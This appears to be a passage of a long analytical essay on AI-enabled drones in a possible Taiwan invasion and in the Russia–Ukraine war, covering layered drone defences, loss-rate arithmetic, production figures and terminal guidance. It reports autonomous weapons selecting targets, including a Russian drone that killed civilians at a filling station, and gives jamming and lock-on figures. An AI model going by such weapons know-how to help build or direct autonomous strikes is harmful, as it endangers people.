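Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, coined the term in June 2024, when he told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Paparo meant that American drones would hold up the PLA until other forces arrived. Pettyjohn and Campbell think Taiwan is better suited to the job. American drones would have to come from distant bases, so they would need more range and cost more, and there would be fewer of them. Taiwanese crews could launch small drones from their own coast, even if the United States stayed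 out of the war.

The idea extends advice from 2008, when William Murray of the US Naval War College urged Taiwan to become a "porcupine", with many small, mobile weapons that the PLA would struggle to find. Taiwan's chief of staff adopted a version of this in 2017, but the armed forces kept buying large, expensive equipment, including eight submarines for $16 billion and 66 F-16 fighters for $8.1 billion.

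Under the new plan, Taiwan would have its crews hide and move during the opening missile barrage rather than try to stop it, and wait to attack until the invasion fleet was at sea.

The outer layer runs from about 80 to 40 kilometres off the coast. Underwater drones would probably strike first, either with small torpedoes or by exploding against a hull. Drone boats carrying at least 180 kilograms of explosive would ram ships at the waterline. One-way attack drones, cheaper decoys and a few anti-ship cruise missiles would approach by air. These weapons can stop a ship without sinking it, because a vessel with wrecked radar and radios may have to go home for repairs. Warships also carry a limited number of defensive missiles, so each one fired at a decoy leaves fewer for the next attack.

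Between 40 and 5 kilometres offshore, drones would lay sea mines and replace them whenever the PLA cleared a path. The mines would slow the landing craft and push them onto predictable routes, where groups of 15 to 20 attack drones would hit them from several directions. Missiles circling in search of aircraft would keep Chinese helicopters and drones away. This layer depends partly on lighter mines that Taiwan still has to develop, since its current ones weigh 600 to 1,000 kilograms, too heavy for most drones to lift.

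Over the last 5 kilometres to shore, Taiwanese soldiers could see the landing craft and attack them with short-range missiles, laser-guided rockets and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using the drone's camera. On the beaches, mines would block the few exits while soldiers used small drones against infantry and anti-tank missiles against vehicles. Wrecked landing craft would get in the way of the next wave.

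### Where AI is needed and where numbers are enough

Weapons would need AI mainly because of jamming. China would disrupt satellite navigation and radio links across the strait, so a weapon in the outer layer has to find its own way there and steer itself into a ship. Some of this requires little intelligence. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that an underwater drone could count passing ships, as some mines do, and wait for one in the middle of the convoy. A more capable drone could compare a ship's magnetic or acoustic signature with a stored example.

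Image recognition, the kind of AI that has drawn the most attention in Ukraine, may be of little use in the outer layer. Pettyjohn and Campbell write in a footnote that camera and computer-vision guidance is "not likely to work" at sea and that the drones would need small radar seekers, which would lock on to any ship. The terminal guidance used in Ukraine does suit the last 5 kilometres, where operators can see the landing craft.

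The plan also avoids the hardest software problem, which is choosing the best target. To go after troop carriers, Taiwan would need live tracks of individual ships and long-range communications, and it should not count on having either. The drones would instead attack whatever they found in a designated area. A drone boat that does this meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. It could also hit the wrong target, because China would surround its amphibious ships with militia boats, decoys and metal reflectors that look large on radar, and a seeker that accepts any ship would accept many of these. Better recognition software would help a good deal here, probably more than the report suggests.

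Drones that arrive together are harder to shoot down than drones that arrive one at a time. Crews can partly coordinate arrivals by timing their launches, but it is harder to get different manufacturers' drones to exchange information. Analysts in The Straits Times' *Sea drone makers compete in Taiwan for soaring investment* name that exchange of information as one of the Taiwanese military's main difficulties.

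Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 one-way drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles, without satellite navigation, would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit two or three. In such a raid, the drones would mainly keep the defenders busy while the missiles get through. A Harpoon costs about $1.4 million, and in 2020 Washington approved the sale of 400 coastal Harpoons to Taiwan. That is enough for eight such raids and about 80 damaged ships, if every raid went as well as calculated and Taiwan lost no launchers beforehand. Taiwan also makes its own anti-ship missiles. The PLA has more than 140 major warships, besides its landing ships and the civilian vessels it would requisition.

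### The arithmetic of repeated crossings

Small changes in the loss rate make a large difference, because a ship lost on one crossing is also missing from all the later ones. Suppose the fleet can carry 19,000 troops per trip, loses the same fraction of its ships, with everyone aboard, on each trip in, and never replaces them. If that fraction is *a*, the number who ever land is

19,000 × (1 − *a*) / *a*

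| Share of fleet lost per crossing | Land on first crossing | Land in first five | Ever land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17,100 | 70,000 | 171,000 |
| 20% | 15,200 | 51,000 | 76,000 |
| 30% | 13,300 | 37,000 | 44,000 |

If Beijing thought it needed 100,000 troops ashore, a loss rate of about 16 per cent per crossing would be enough to stop it. At 30 per cent, more than half of the troops who land would arrive in the first two crossings, so the defenders on the beaches would face the largest landings early.

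The biggest omission is civilian shipping. The PLA plans to add requisitioned merchant ships and has been building barges that can serve as artificial harbours. These ships would be easy targets until Chinese troops held the coast, so they might add little at first and a great deal later. Even modest replacement changes the result. If China could add room for 3,000 troops between crossings, a fleet that lost 30 per cent of its capacity each time would settle at room for 10,000 troops, and 7,000 would land on every crossing after that.

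The calculation also leaves out airborne troops, deaths ashore and the supplies that would take up space needed for soldiers. It keeps the loss rate constant, though Taiwan's stocks would shrink and its launch crews would suffer losses. If the defence destroyed 30 per cent of the first wave but only 5 per cent of the sixth, it would not have stopped the invasion.

### Taiwan's drones, planned and built

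In June 2026 Taiwan's government proposed to buy 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 drone boats (Lariosa, 2026, *Taiwan Budget Calls for $6.6B for Attack Drones, Unmanned Surface Vessels*). The armed forces had about 5,000 drones at the time, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews.

Taiwan's drone output is uncertain. Pettyjohn and Campbell use an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 a year, against an official target of 180,000 a year by 2028. That estimate was already out of date. In May an economics ministry official put capacity at about 15,000 a month and expected it to pass 100,000 a month by 2030, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan targets 100,000 monthly drone output, export growth* (2026). Exports rose from 3,472 drones in 2024 to 122,726 in 2025 and 191,373 in the first half of 2026, according to finance ministry statistics in Taipei Times' *As drone exports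 surge, stable foreign demand remains elusive* (2026). The 2026 exports average about 32,000 a month, roughly twice the stated capacity, so the two ministries are presumably counting different things.

Taiwan's drone export boom is weak evidence that its industry could supply the outer layer of the defence. Taiwan earned $93 million from drone exports in 2025, or about $760 per drone. At that price, most of them must be small, short-range machines, which would be useful on the beaches but could not carry a 50-kilogram warhead to a ship 80 kilometres away.

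Taiwan's factories could in theory handle the planned purchase of 208,200 attack drones, which comes to fewer than 3,000 a month over six years. A war would require far more. Ukraine made about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, so Taiwan's whole six-year order equals less than a month of Ukrainian output. Wellington Koo, Taiwan's defence minister, expects stocks to run out quickly in a war, so he wants more factories at home.

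Taiwanese drones still rely on foreign parts. According to the *Taipei Times* article, a study by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET) found that manufacturers import AI-enabled flight software, software for autonomous missions and several kinds of chip, and that domestic replacements may take two or three years to reach mass production. DSET is government-funded and helped to arrange the CNAS team's research trip. Most of the battery cells and rare-earth magnets come from China. In *Taiwan pushes for role in non-China drone supply chains*, Wu Tsung-tsong, who chairs Taiwan's main industrial research institute, said the island was two to three years behind the United States and Europe in drone software and integration. Taiwan is therefore weaker in the part of the plan that depends on AI than its reputation for making chips would suggest.

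### Hutto's objections

Wes Hutto, who teaches at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute in June 2026 that the plan was "creative and brilliant" as a military operation, but he did not expect Taiwan to carry it out.

One reason is that Taiwan wants conventional armed forces. Hutto argues that states buy fighters, destroyers and submarines partly to look like states, and that Taiwan has more reason than most to do this because few governments recognise it. It owns several hundred fighters and more than a thousand armoured vehicles, but fewer than 50 of the larger long-endurance drones. Hutto doubts that Taiwan's officers would give up the old arsenal for a new one unless the United States abandoned the island, and by then it might be too late.

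Politics is another obstacle. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which holds the presidency, and the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest party in the opposition that controls parliament, disagree about how to defend Taiwan and even about how serious the threat from China is. Fortifying the island might also mean giving the army more power than people who lived under martial law would welcome. Ukraine is not an attractive model for voters either, after more than four years of war on its own territory.

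Hutto's last objection is that a plan designed to work without the Americans could weaken the will to resist, which the plan relies on once Chinese troops are ashore. In a survey published in 2024, Taiwanese people who lacked confidence in their armed forces were less willing to fight than those who had it, especially if they did not expect American troops to come. Hutto concludes that only a clear American commitment would make the defence credible, with or without drones. The survey found a correlation, however, and Hutto acknowledges that it does not prove that a change of equipment would make people less willing to fight.

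Pettyjohn and Campbell had anticipated part of this three months earlier in their March 2026 article, *Hellscape Taiwan*. They concede that the defence ministry may go on resisting, but point out that drones are cheap enough for Taiwan to buy traditional weapons as well. They also see self-reliance as a hedge in case the United States stays out, whereas Hutto sees it as an excuse for Washington to do so.

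Taiwan has partly answered the objection about force structure since June. At least two marine battalions have given up their tanks and become drone units, according to Hindustan Times' *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. An unnamed defence official told the Taipei Times that the army plans to put drone units under its artillery headquarters, according to UA.News' *Taiwan launches military reform focused on drones and artillery*. But Koo admits that some of the new units will have no drones until the government finds the money.

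Taiwan's parliament has been slow to fund the drones. In May the opposition cut the drone purchases from President Lai Ching-te's $40 billion special defence budget. On 27 August parliament passed its own drone law, worth NT$240 billion ($7.6 billion), a little less than the price of those 66 F-16s. The law caps spending at NT$40 billion a year for six years and puts the money in the ordinary annual budget, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Taiwan’s Parliament Finally Passes Drone Bill to Back Hedgehog Strategy*. None of it can be spent until parliament passes the 2027 budget. Parliament passed the 2026 budget a record 266 days late, but the KMT dropped its threat to cut that budget's drone money by 70 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026). Hutto was right about the quarrelling, but so far it has only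 delayed the drones.

Pettyjohn thinks six years is long enough to build the industry and make the plan work, but expects training people to use drones to be harder than buying them. Taiwan's training is still far from adequate. Focus Taiwan's *Ministry to review drone training hours for reservists* (2026) reports that reservists, who would make up much of a wartime army, get two hours of drone instruction in their refresher courses, and that the defence ministry agreed to review this after lawmakers complained.

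### Blockade, pressure short of war and Chinese swarms

Besides an invasion, Chinese military writers have planned for a missile strike campaign and a blockade. Only an invasion would assure control of the island, but it is also the riskiest of the three. If drones make it even riskier, Beijing may turn to a blockade, which doesn't require landing craft.

The hellscape would be much less useful against a blockade. Chinese ships could turn freighters away from well outside the 80-kilometre line. Taiwan's longer-range drones could reach them, but Taipei would have to decide whether to fire first, possibly on coast guard vessels carrying out what Beijing would describe as inspections. A long blockade would favour China, since Taiwan's energy and supplies come by sea, including the batteries and magnets for more drones. Unmanned vessels would still help by watching the sea lanes and clearing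 mines. But Beijing could tighten or relax a blockade as it went along, which it cannot do with an invasion, so a blockade would be less risky.

China already puts routine pressure on Taiwan short of war. It sent a record 244 coast guard, research and other vessels to the area in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Taiwán exhibió drones marinos para enfrentar la presión del régimen de China* (2026), and Taiwan's coast guard reported driving off 16 Chinese ships on 18 October. Attack drones have not deterred this activity and probably could not, because a threat to sink a research ship is not believable. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that their plan suits a large invasion and does not apply to these lower-level threats. Fighters that would not last long in a war are useful here because they can meet Chinese aircraft every day without shooting. Taiwan's coast guard is also buying 25 unmanned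 boats, which can shadow intruders and spare its crews.

The PLA can also use drone swarms. Ian Easton of the US Naval War College told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese planners see them as one of the keys to future war and intend to use large numbers of them against Taiwan. China has the industry to build them. DJI, a Shenzhen company, holds 70 to 80 per cent of the world market for commercial drones, and Taiwanese models cost two or three times as much as DJI's. Chinese drones could search for launch crews during the opening strikes, when the crews most need to stay hidden. Easton warns that if a surprise attack disabled the key units, the invasion fleet would meet "small raids and harassing strikes" instead of decisive swarms.

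China is also improving its drone detection and jamming, according to *대만, 우크라이나의 ‘가성비 전쟁’ 재현할 수 있을까* (2026), an analysis in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. Terminal guidance works well against jamming but not against guns, interceptor drones or decoys. AI could help Chinese warships distinguish armed drones from decoys and save their missiles for the armed ones, which would make the decoys much less useful. No public test shows how well either side's systems identify decoys. The plan's estimate of ten ships per raid is based on China's current defences, but Taiwan will be buying its drones until about 2032.

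### What Washington and Taipei think Beijing intends

In March 2026, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, judged that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification. The intelligence agencies think Beijing prefers to take the island without force but is still building the means to use it. Earlier editions made no definite judgement about Beijing's plans. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. A government can prepare for a war it does not plan to start, so this is compatible with the 2026 assessment.

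Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, objected in Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat* that intentions can change overnight and that American policy should be based on what China is building. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called Taiwan an internal affair and told Washington to "stop hyping up the China threat theory", according to The Standard's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026).

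On 1 October, unnamed American officials told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was unlikely. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports their reasons, which were that anti-corruption purges had set back the PLA's readiness and that Beijing hoped Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a government it preferred. The officials thought that China might consider force after 2028 if the DPP won again, especially if Lai were re-elected.

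In October 2026, Taiwan's defence ministry was watching for a large exercise around the island, which the PLA had staged every year from 2022 to 2025 but not yet in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026). Cathy Fang of DSET says Taiwan must now deal with constant pressure at sea as well as the threat of an amphibious attack.

None of these assessments cites drones or AI as a deterrent to China. The intelligence agencies write that Chinese officials know an amphibious invasion would be "extremely challenging" and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. The agencies expect Beijing to weigh its own readiness, Taiwan's politics and the likely American response. In the earlier formula, the difficult crossing and possible American intervention lower *p*, the chance of success, while the hope of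 a friendlier government in Taipei raises *S*, the value of waiting. President Trump has also said that Xi Jinping promised not to attack while Trump is in office, but Beijing has never confirmed this.

American and Taiwanese officials expect drones to deter an invasion in future. Raymond Greene, Washington's de facto ambassador in Taipei, has said that nothing would deter a conflict more effectively than a "hornet's nest" of them. But the money for them will arrive in yearly instalments, probably from 2027 to 2032, and each one gives Beijing a reason to expect an invasion to get harder, which could encourage it to attack early. The PLA's current problems make an early attack less likely, but American officials make that assessment only up to 2028, when much of the drone force will still be on order.

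## What AI has changed in Ukraine, where deterrence had already failed

Nothing deterred Russia from invading Ukraine in February 2022. Neither army was working seriously on image-recognising drones until about mid-2023, so the invasion did not test whether such weapons can prevent an attack. The war can show whether they lower an attacker's chance of success (*p* in the earlier formula) once fighting has begun. Snyder would have called that defence. It still bears on deterrence, because Russian leaders now know from experience what a further offensive would face, and roughly what a second invasion would face if this war ended in a ceasefire.

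### How terminal guidance gets past jamming

Ukrainian operators told Kateryna Bondar, whose 2025 CSIS study examines AI in the war, that cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones succeed on 10 to 15 per cent of missions. Even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 per cent. A pilot has to control tilt, turn and throttle by hand, using video that can lag by two or three seconds. Hills and buildings block radio waves, so the pilot may lose the picture as the drone descends.

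Jamming makes this worse. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses. Russian units put small jammers beside valuable equipment, and these cut a drone's link to its operator within 200 to 300 metres. Larger transmitters cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones as well.

Terminal guidance avoids both problems over roughly the last 500 metres. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian module maker, has demonstrated its version to Bondar and to reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The pilot finds a target in a magnified part of the picture and flips a switch, and the software draws a square around the target. One algorithm then follows the target while a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. A second algorithm flies the drone, and the pilot lets go of the stick.

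In the NPR demonstration, the drone carried no explosive and its target was an old car that an employee drove along a dirt road. Another widely used system, VGI-9, lets the pilot make small corrections while the link lasts, for example to steer towards a tank's thinner armour.

The method works only if the pilot can lock on before the drone comes within the jammer's range. If a jammer reaches 300 metres and the pilot can lock on at 500, the jammer takes effect too late. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone crosses those last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If the camera cannot make out the target until 250 metres, the pilot loses the picture before choosing a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), cites one Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets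 at 500 metres.

Russian jammers along the front line cause a different problem because they can break the link soon after launch, long before any target is in view. The pilot can set VGI-9's cruise control to hold the drone's height, speed and direction through the jammed zone, in the hope that the link returns on the far side.

Both armies have also countered jamming without AI, by using fibre-optic drones. These drones unreel a thin cable that carries their video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian developers built them in parallel with machine vision, probably to avoid waiting for the software to mature, and Russian forces used them to great effect from mid-2024.

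### What the hit rates are worth

Bondar's best-known finding is that autonomous navigation raises an attack drone's success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate comes from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, including people who sell the equipment. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed that the figures were correct, but Bondar gives no counts of launches and hits.

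Operators told Bondar that guided drones strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably hit the tank but may not destroy it. It is unclear whether the higher figure covers every drone launched or only those whose pilots locked on. Units that received scarce modules may also have saved them for good crews and good targets. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) repeated the numbers a year later, but its source was Bondar's study, so it does not independently confirm them.

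If the estimate is even roughly right, the effect is large. Suppose each drone hits with probability *h*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is then

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

| Situation | Hit rate per drone | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | 15% | 15 |
| Guidance, but half the drones fail before lock-on | 37.5% | 5 |
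| Skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 5 |
| Guidance, at Bondar's estimate | 75% | 2 |

Bondar's interviewees said a target that used to take eight or nine drones now takes one or two. The formula fits this fairly well, since eight or nine drones with a 15 per cent hit rate each have a 73 to 77 per cent chance of at least one hit, about the same as one guided drone at 75 per cent.

The second row shows how much the benefit of guidance depends on the drone getting close enough to lock on. If half the drones are lost on the way, guidance makes an ordinary pilot as effective as a skilled one, which is still worthwhile for a module that costs $50 to $100. The assumption that drones succeed or fail independently is also weak. A jammer that stops the first unguided drone will probably stop the next 14, which makes guidance more valuable than the table suggests. But a decoy that fools one guided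 drone may fool every drone running the same software.

These gains apply only to drones that carry the software. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Kyiv contracted for in 2024, Bondar could identify only 10,000 with AI guidance, though the true number may be much higher. Bondar thought that the armed forces wanted it on half of the drones they bought in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* calculated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That looks too high, because 2 million drones with a 15 per cent hit rate would score 300,000 hits, and raising the rate to 75 per cent for half of them would bring the total to 900,000, three times as many.

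### From "not here yet" to 10,000 Hornets

In June 2025 Stepanenko judged that neither side had used AI drones at scale. The manufacturer who complained about cameras had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". It worked reasonably well on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get small quadcopters within range of a target, and the software had trouble following moving targets. A Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on fibre-optic drones.

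By the following summer this judgement was out of date for at least one class of weapon. A defence source told the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and comes from Perennial Autonomy, an American company that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded under another name.

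Nick Brown of Janes told the BBC that Ukrainian crews launch Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where software trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment finds military targets (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The targets include supply vehicles on the roads to Crimea. A pilot with an ordinary radio could not do this at all, so hit rates understate what AI adds here.

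The figure rests on one unnamed source. On the same day, a Russian security official told the state agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew by themselves along programmed routes. Flying a programmed route requires no target recognition. The figure of 10,000 in three months is about 110 a day, equal to just over 1 per cent of Ukraine's daily FPV drone production in 2025.

Evidence about those smaller drones is mixed. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's drone. A soldier told Radio Svoboda, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, that the software detects a target from a kilometre away when the soldier cannot. But an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed Russian equipment that good pilots could spot.

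As Brown describes it, the Hornet picks its own target within an area, which fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukraine officially prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal. These accounts seem compatible only if Kyiv reads its rule narrowly or an operator still approves each Hornet strike.

New details have also come out about the reported autonomous killings near Chasiv Yar in 2024. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then began to search. They sent back no video, so the unit later flew piloted drones over the area, found several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them, though other artillery or drones could have killed the soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the developer who told the story, said that the defence ministry's ban had prevented wider use and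 that officials were discussing a looser rule with companies, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV noted that Kokhanovskyy was not at the test and that the ministry did not answer questions about it.

### Russia's AI drones

Russia was first to use machine vision, on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023, and had trouble with it. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Russia then seems to have dropped the feature for a time. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, has since examined data from drones made by the Lancet's manufacturer. He told Euromaidan Press that their AI "is getting better and better".

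Russia has gone further with other models. In May 2025 a Ukrainian expert saw a new type flying in groups of two to six, with coloured wings so that the drones could recognise one another. It reportedly navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, chooses its own target and can strike without human authorisation. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day as a test. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes another Russian drone, the V2U, as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, but concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission alone.

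By July 2026 the same approach had reached the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, examined one that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that he had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U, which he believes Russia uses to train its software. Such a drone emits no radio signal, so soldiers' portable detectors don't pick it up. On 3 July the Ukrainian outlet DSnews reported that he believed Russia had begun using the autonomous version on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, a city close to the front.

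Three days later a Molniya hit a filling station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times concluded that no human had guided it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the evidence. None of the roughly six drones in the group transmitted. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson computers worth a few hundred dollars, but no control antennas. The drone's computer was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept it on course and the code listing the kinds of object it attacked.

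All of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The reporters photographed the computers in two other Molniyas, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence for full autonomy is still better than for the Ukrainian test, because investigators had hardware to examine. The investigators believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a filling station, where the software looks for something it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. If so, a person in the Russian army chose a civilian filling station, and the software chose which part of it to hit.

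Russia also puts recognition software on some of its long-range Geran drones, which it fires at Kyiv. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the BBC in December 2026 that Russian target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Lee expects Russia to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to add AI to them to get past Ukrainian air defences.

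Human pilots steer many of the drones that accurately hit targets in Kyiv. Until February 2026, Russian crews flew some of them by satellite, using Starlink terminals without permission. After SpaceX blocked the terminals, the Russians fitted drones with mesh radios, which pass the signal from one aircraft to the next. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how a jet-powered Geran hit a Kyiv business centre in September while a second drone circled almost three kilometres above, relaying the control signal and filming. Michael Bohnert of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called this relay technique "a 15-year-old consumer technology" that is hard only because everything is moving. Russia's effort to put its pilots back in control suggests that its commanders don't yet trust software to hit their most valuable targets.

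### How quickly each side copies the other

Bondar reports that either army can copy the other's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes software much harder to copy. VGI-9 needs a PIN before each mission, so anyone who captures the drone can make little use of its targeting. The Molniya's computer was unencrypted, so the Ukrainians learned what the drone looks for and therefore what to hide or disguise.

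Copying a part takes weeks, but the time an army needs to field a reply in numbers is much longer.

| One side's move | The other side's position |
|---|---|
| Russia puts machine vision on the Lancet-3, mid to late 2023 | Ukraine demonstrates its own machine-vision drones in March 2024 |
| Russia scales up fibre-optic drones, mid-2024 | Ukraine is still trying to catch up in June 2025 |
| SpaceX cuts off Russia's Starlink terminals, February 2026 | Russia flies drones on mesh radio by late summer 2026 |
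| Russia raises its jet-drone attacks from 350 in June 2026 to 2,800 in August | Four Ukrainian companies are testing missiles to shoot them down by early September |

Most of these replies took between a few months and a year. Fibre-optic drones, the simplest technology, took Ukraine the longest, apparently because Russia could manufacture them faster. The jet drones succeed because of their speed rather than AI. They fly at more than 600 kilometres an hour, too fast for Ukraine's interceptor drones, according to *Noile drone rusești cu motor cu reacție copleșesc apărarea aeriană a Ucrainei*, a version of BBC reporting in the Moldovan newspaper Timpul. Earlier in the year, by President Zelensky's count, Ukraine had been shooting down 94 per cent of Russia's long-range drones.

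Recognition software also has countermeasures, some of them very cheap. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, the Russians changed the paint on their aircraft and laid tyres on them so that they no longer matched the images a drone might carry. Snow can likewise confuse a model trained on summer footage. Ukrainian developers respond by retraining on new footage, which Bondar describes as continuous work.

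Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that whichever side first achieves a breakthrough in AI may gain an insurmountable advantage in a period beginning around 2027, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Nothing in the war so far suggests that a lead would be insurmountable. Each one has lasted months, and the two sides have different strengths. Ukraine has better data because of Delta, a shared battlefield system that stores drone footage, while Russia is better at mass production. Even so, a side with a six-month lead could take a great deal of territory.

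### Whether AI favours the defender

In Ukraine, drones have made large troop movements almost impossible for both armies, according to an AFP report in Diena.lt's *Ukrainos kariuomenė pradėjo kontrpuolimą prie Lymano*. Russia's advance sped up in August 2026 but was still far slower than in the earlier years of the war. This supports the claim that cheap drones help the defender, although people flew most of the drones involved.

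The main evidence on the other side is Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near the town of Lyman in Donetsk Oblast. According to the French analyst Clément Molin, it began in late May 2026. The Third Army Corps kept it secret until 15 September, when the corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said his troops had cleared Russian infiltrators from 75 square kilometres and retaken another 10. The Insider's *Ukrainian forces liberate 75 square kilometers in Operation Vivaldi near Lyman* (2026) reported that Molin had already put the gains at more than 200 square kilometres. The corps later raised its total to 176, and by November the figure was 277, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Quiet Counteroffensive* (2026).

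Observers disagree about how much Vivaldi matters. Molin called it one of Ukraine's most significant victories of the year. According to London Business News' *Ukraine’s Vivaldi offensive punches through Russian lines* (2026), ISW judged that operations in the area had an "operationally significant" effect because they disrupted a Russian attempt to encircle the fortified cities of northern Donetsk and in some places wiped out two years of Russian gains. The Russian defence ministry dismissed the results as a distraction and described failed raids by small groups, according to Soha's *Kế nghi binh của Ukraine khiến Nga tổn thất 2.000 quân*. In September, Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Operation Vivaldi’ pushed Russian forces back around Lyman in the Donbas* (2026) reported that published footage showed Russia's position had worsened, but that nothing confirmed its troops had retreated across the Chornyi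 Zherebets river.

The most telling evidence may come from Russian military bloggers who support the war, since they have no reason to invent a Ukrainian success. One wrote on 6 September that Ukraine had been counterattacking for two and a half months while the Russian command tried not to notice, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Through the fog of war, Ukraine reveals 'Operation Vivaldi' counterattack near Lyman* (2026). Still, Ukraine took more than five months to win 277 square kilometres, about 1 per cent of Donetsk Oblast, at a rate of less than two square kilometres a day.

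It is not clear what AI contributed. Ukrainian drones attacked Russian supplies until the Russians moved fuel depots and supply lines back across the border. Heavy drones carried armed ground robots behind Russian positions, and the corps turned old armoured carriers into unmanned bombs. A special unit misled the Russians about the operation, which drew their reserves to the wrong place. False reports that Russian officers sent to their superiors also helped the Ukrainians, and on 1 September Vladimir Putin announced the capture of Sviatohirsk, a town well behind Ukrainian lines.

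Ukraine took a Russian position in April 2026 with robots and drones and no infantry. Such machines can work by remote control, and in a similar attack in December 2024 people steered every one. Revishvili (2026), in *Operation Vivaldi*, credits careful planning, secrecy and clever tactics, and concludes that manoeuvre is still possible.

Attacking infantry remained exposed. In *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (Terajima, 2026), a Ukrainian soldier describes crossing a minefield and a river under Russian artillery fire before a swarm of FPV drones began hunting him.

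AI may help attackers more far behind the front than near it. Near the front, guided drones mostly help whichever side is dug in, but farther back they help whichever side can find and reach the other's supplies. Hornets, for example, find the lorries that bring ammunition, food and fuel to troops in the trenches. George Barros of ISW argues that such strikes push Russian logistics farther from the front and show that the war is "not a stalemate". Russia could do the same to Ukrainian supply lines, perhaps starting by adding recognition software to more Gerans.

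### Could an AI-equipped Ukraine deter a second invasion?

No ceasefire was in force in early December 2026. According to a headline that ran beside UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), The New York Times reported in September that President Trump would offer Putin economic deals before the end of the war. On 2 December a Russian attack killed 24 people in Ukraine and injured 90, UNN reported. Arguments about deterrence after a ceasefire therefore concern a situation that may be some way off. Halldale, which covers military training, wrote in 2025 that drone autonomy might influence the terms of a future peace.

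A stock of 100,000 drones would score about 15,000 hits at a hit rate of 15 per cent, and 75,000 at 75 per cent. Ukraine would find such a stock easier to keep in peacetime than a million soldiers. Crews can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, according to Bondar, so reservists could operate the drones soon after a call-up.

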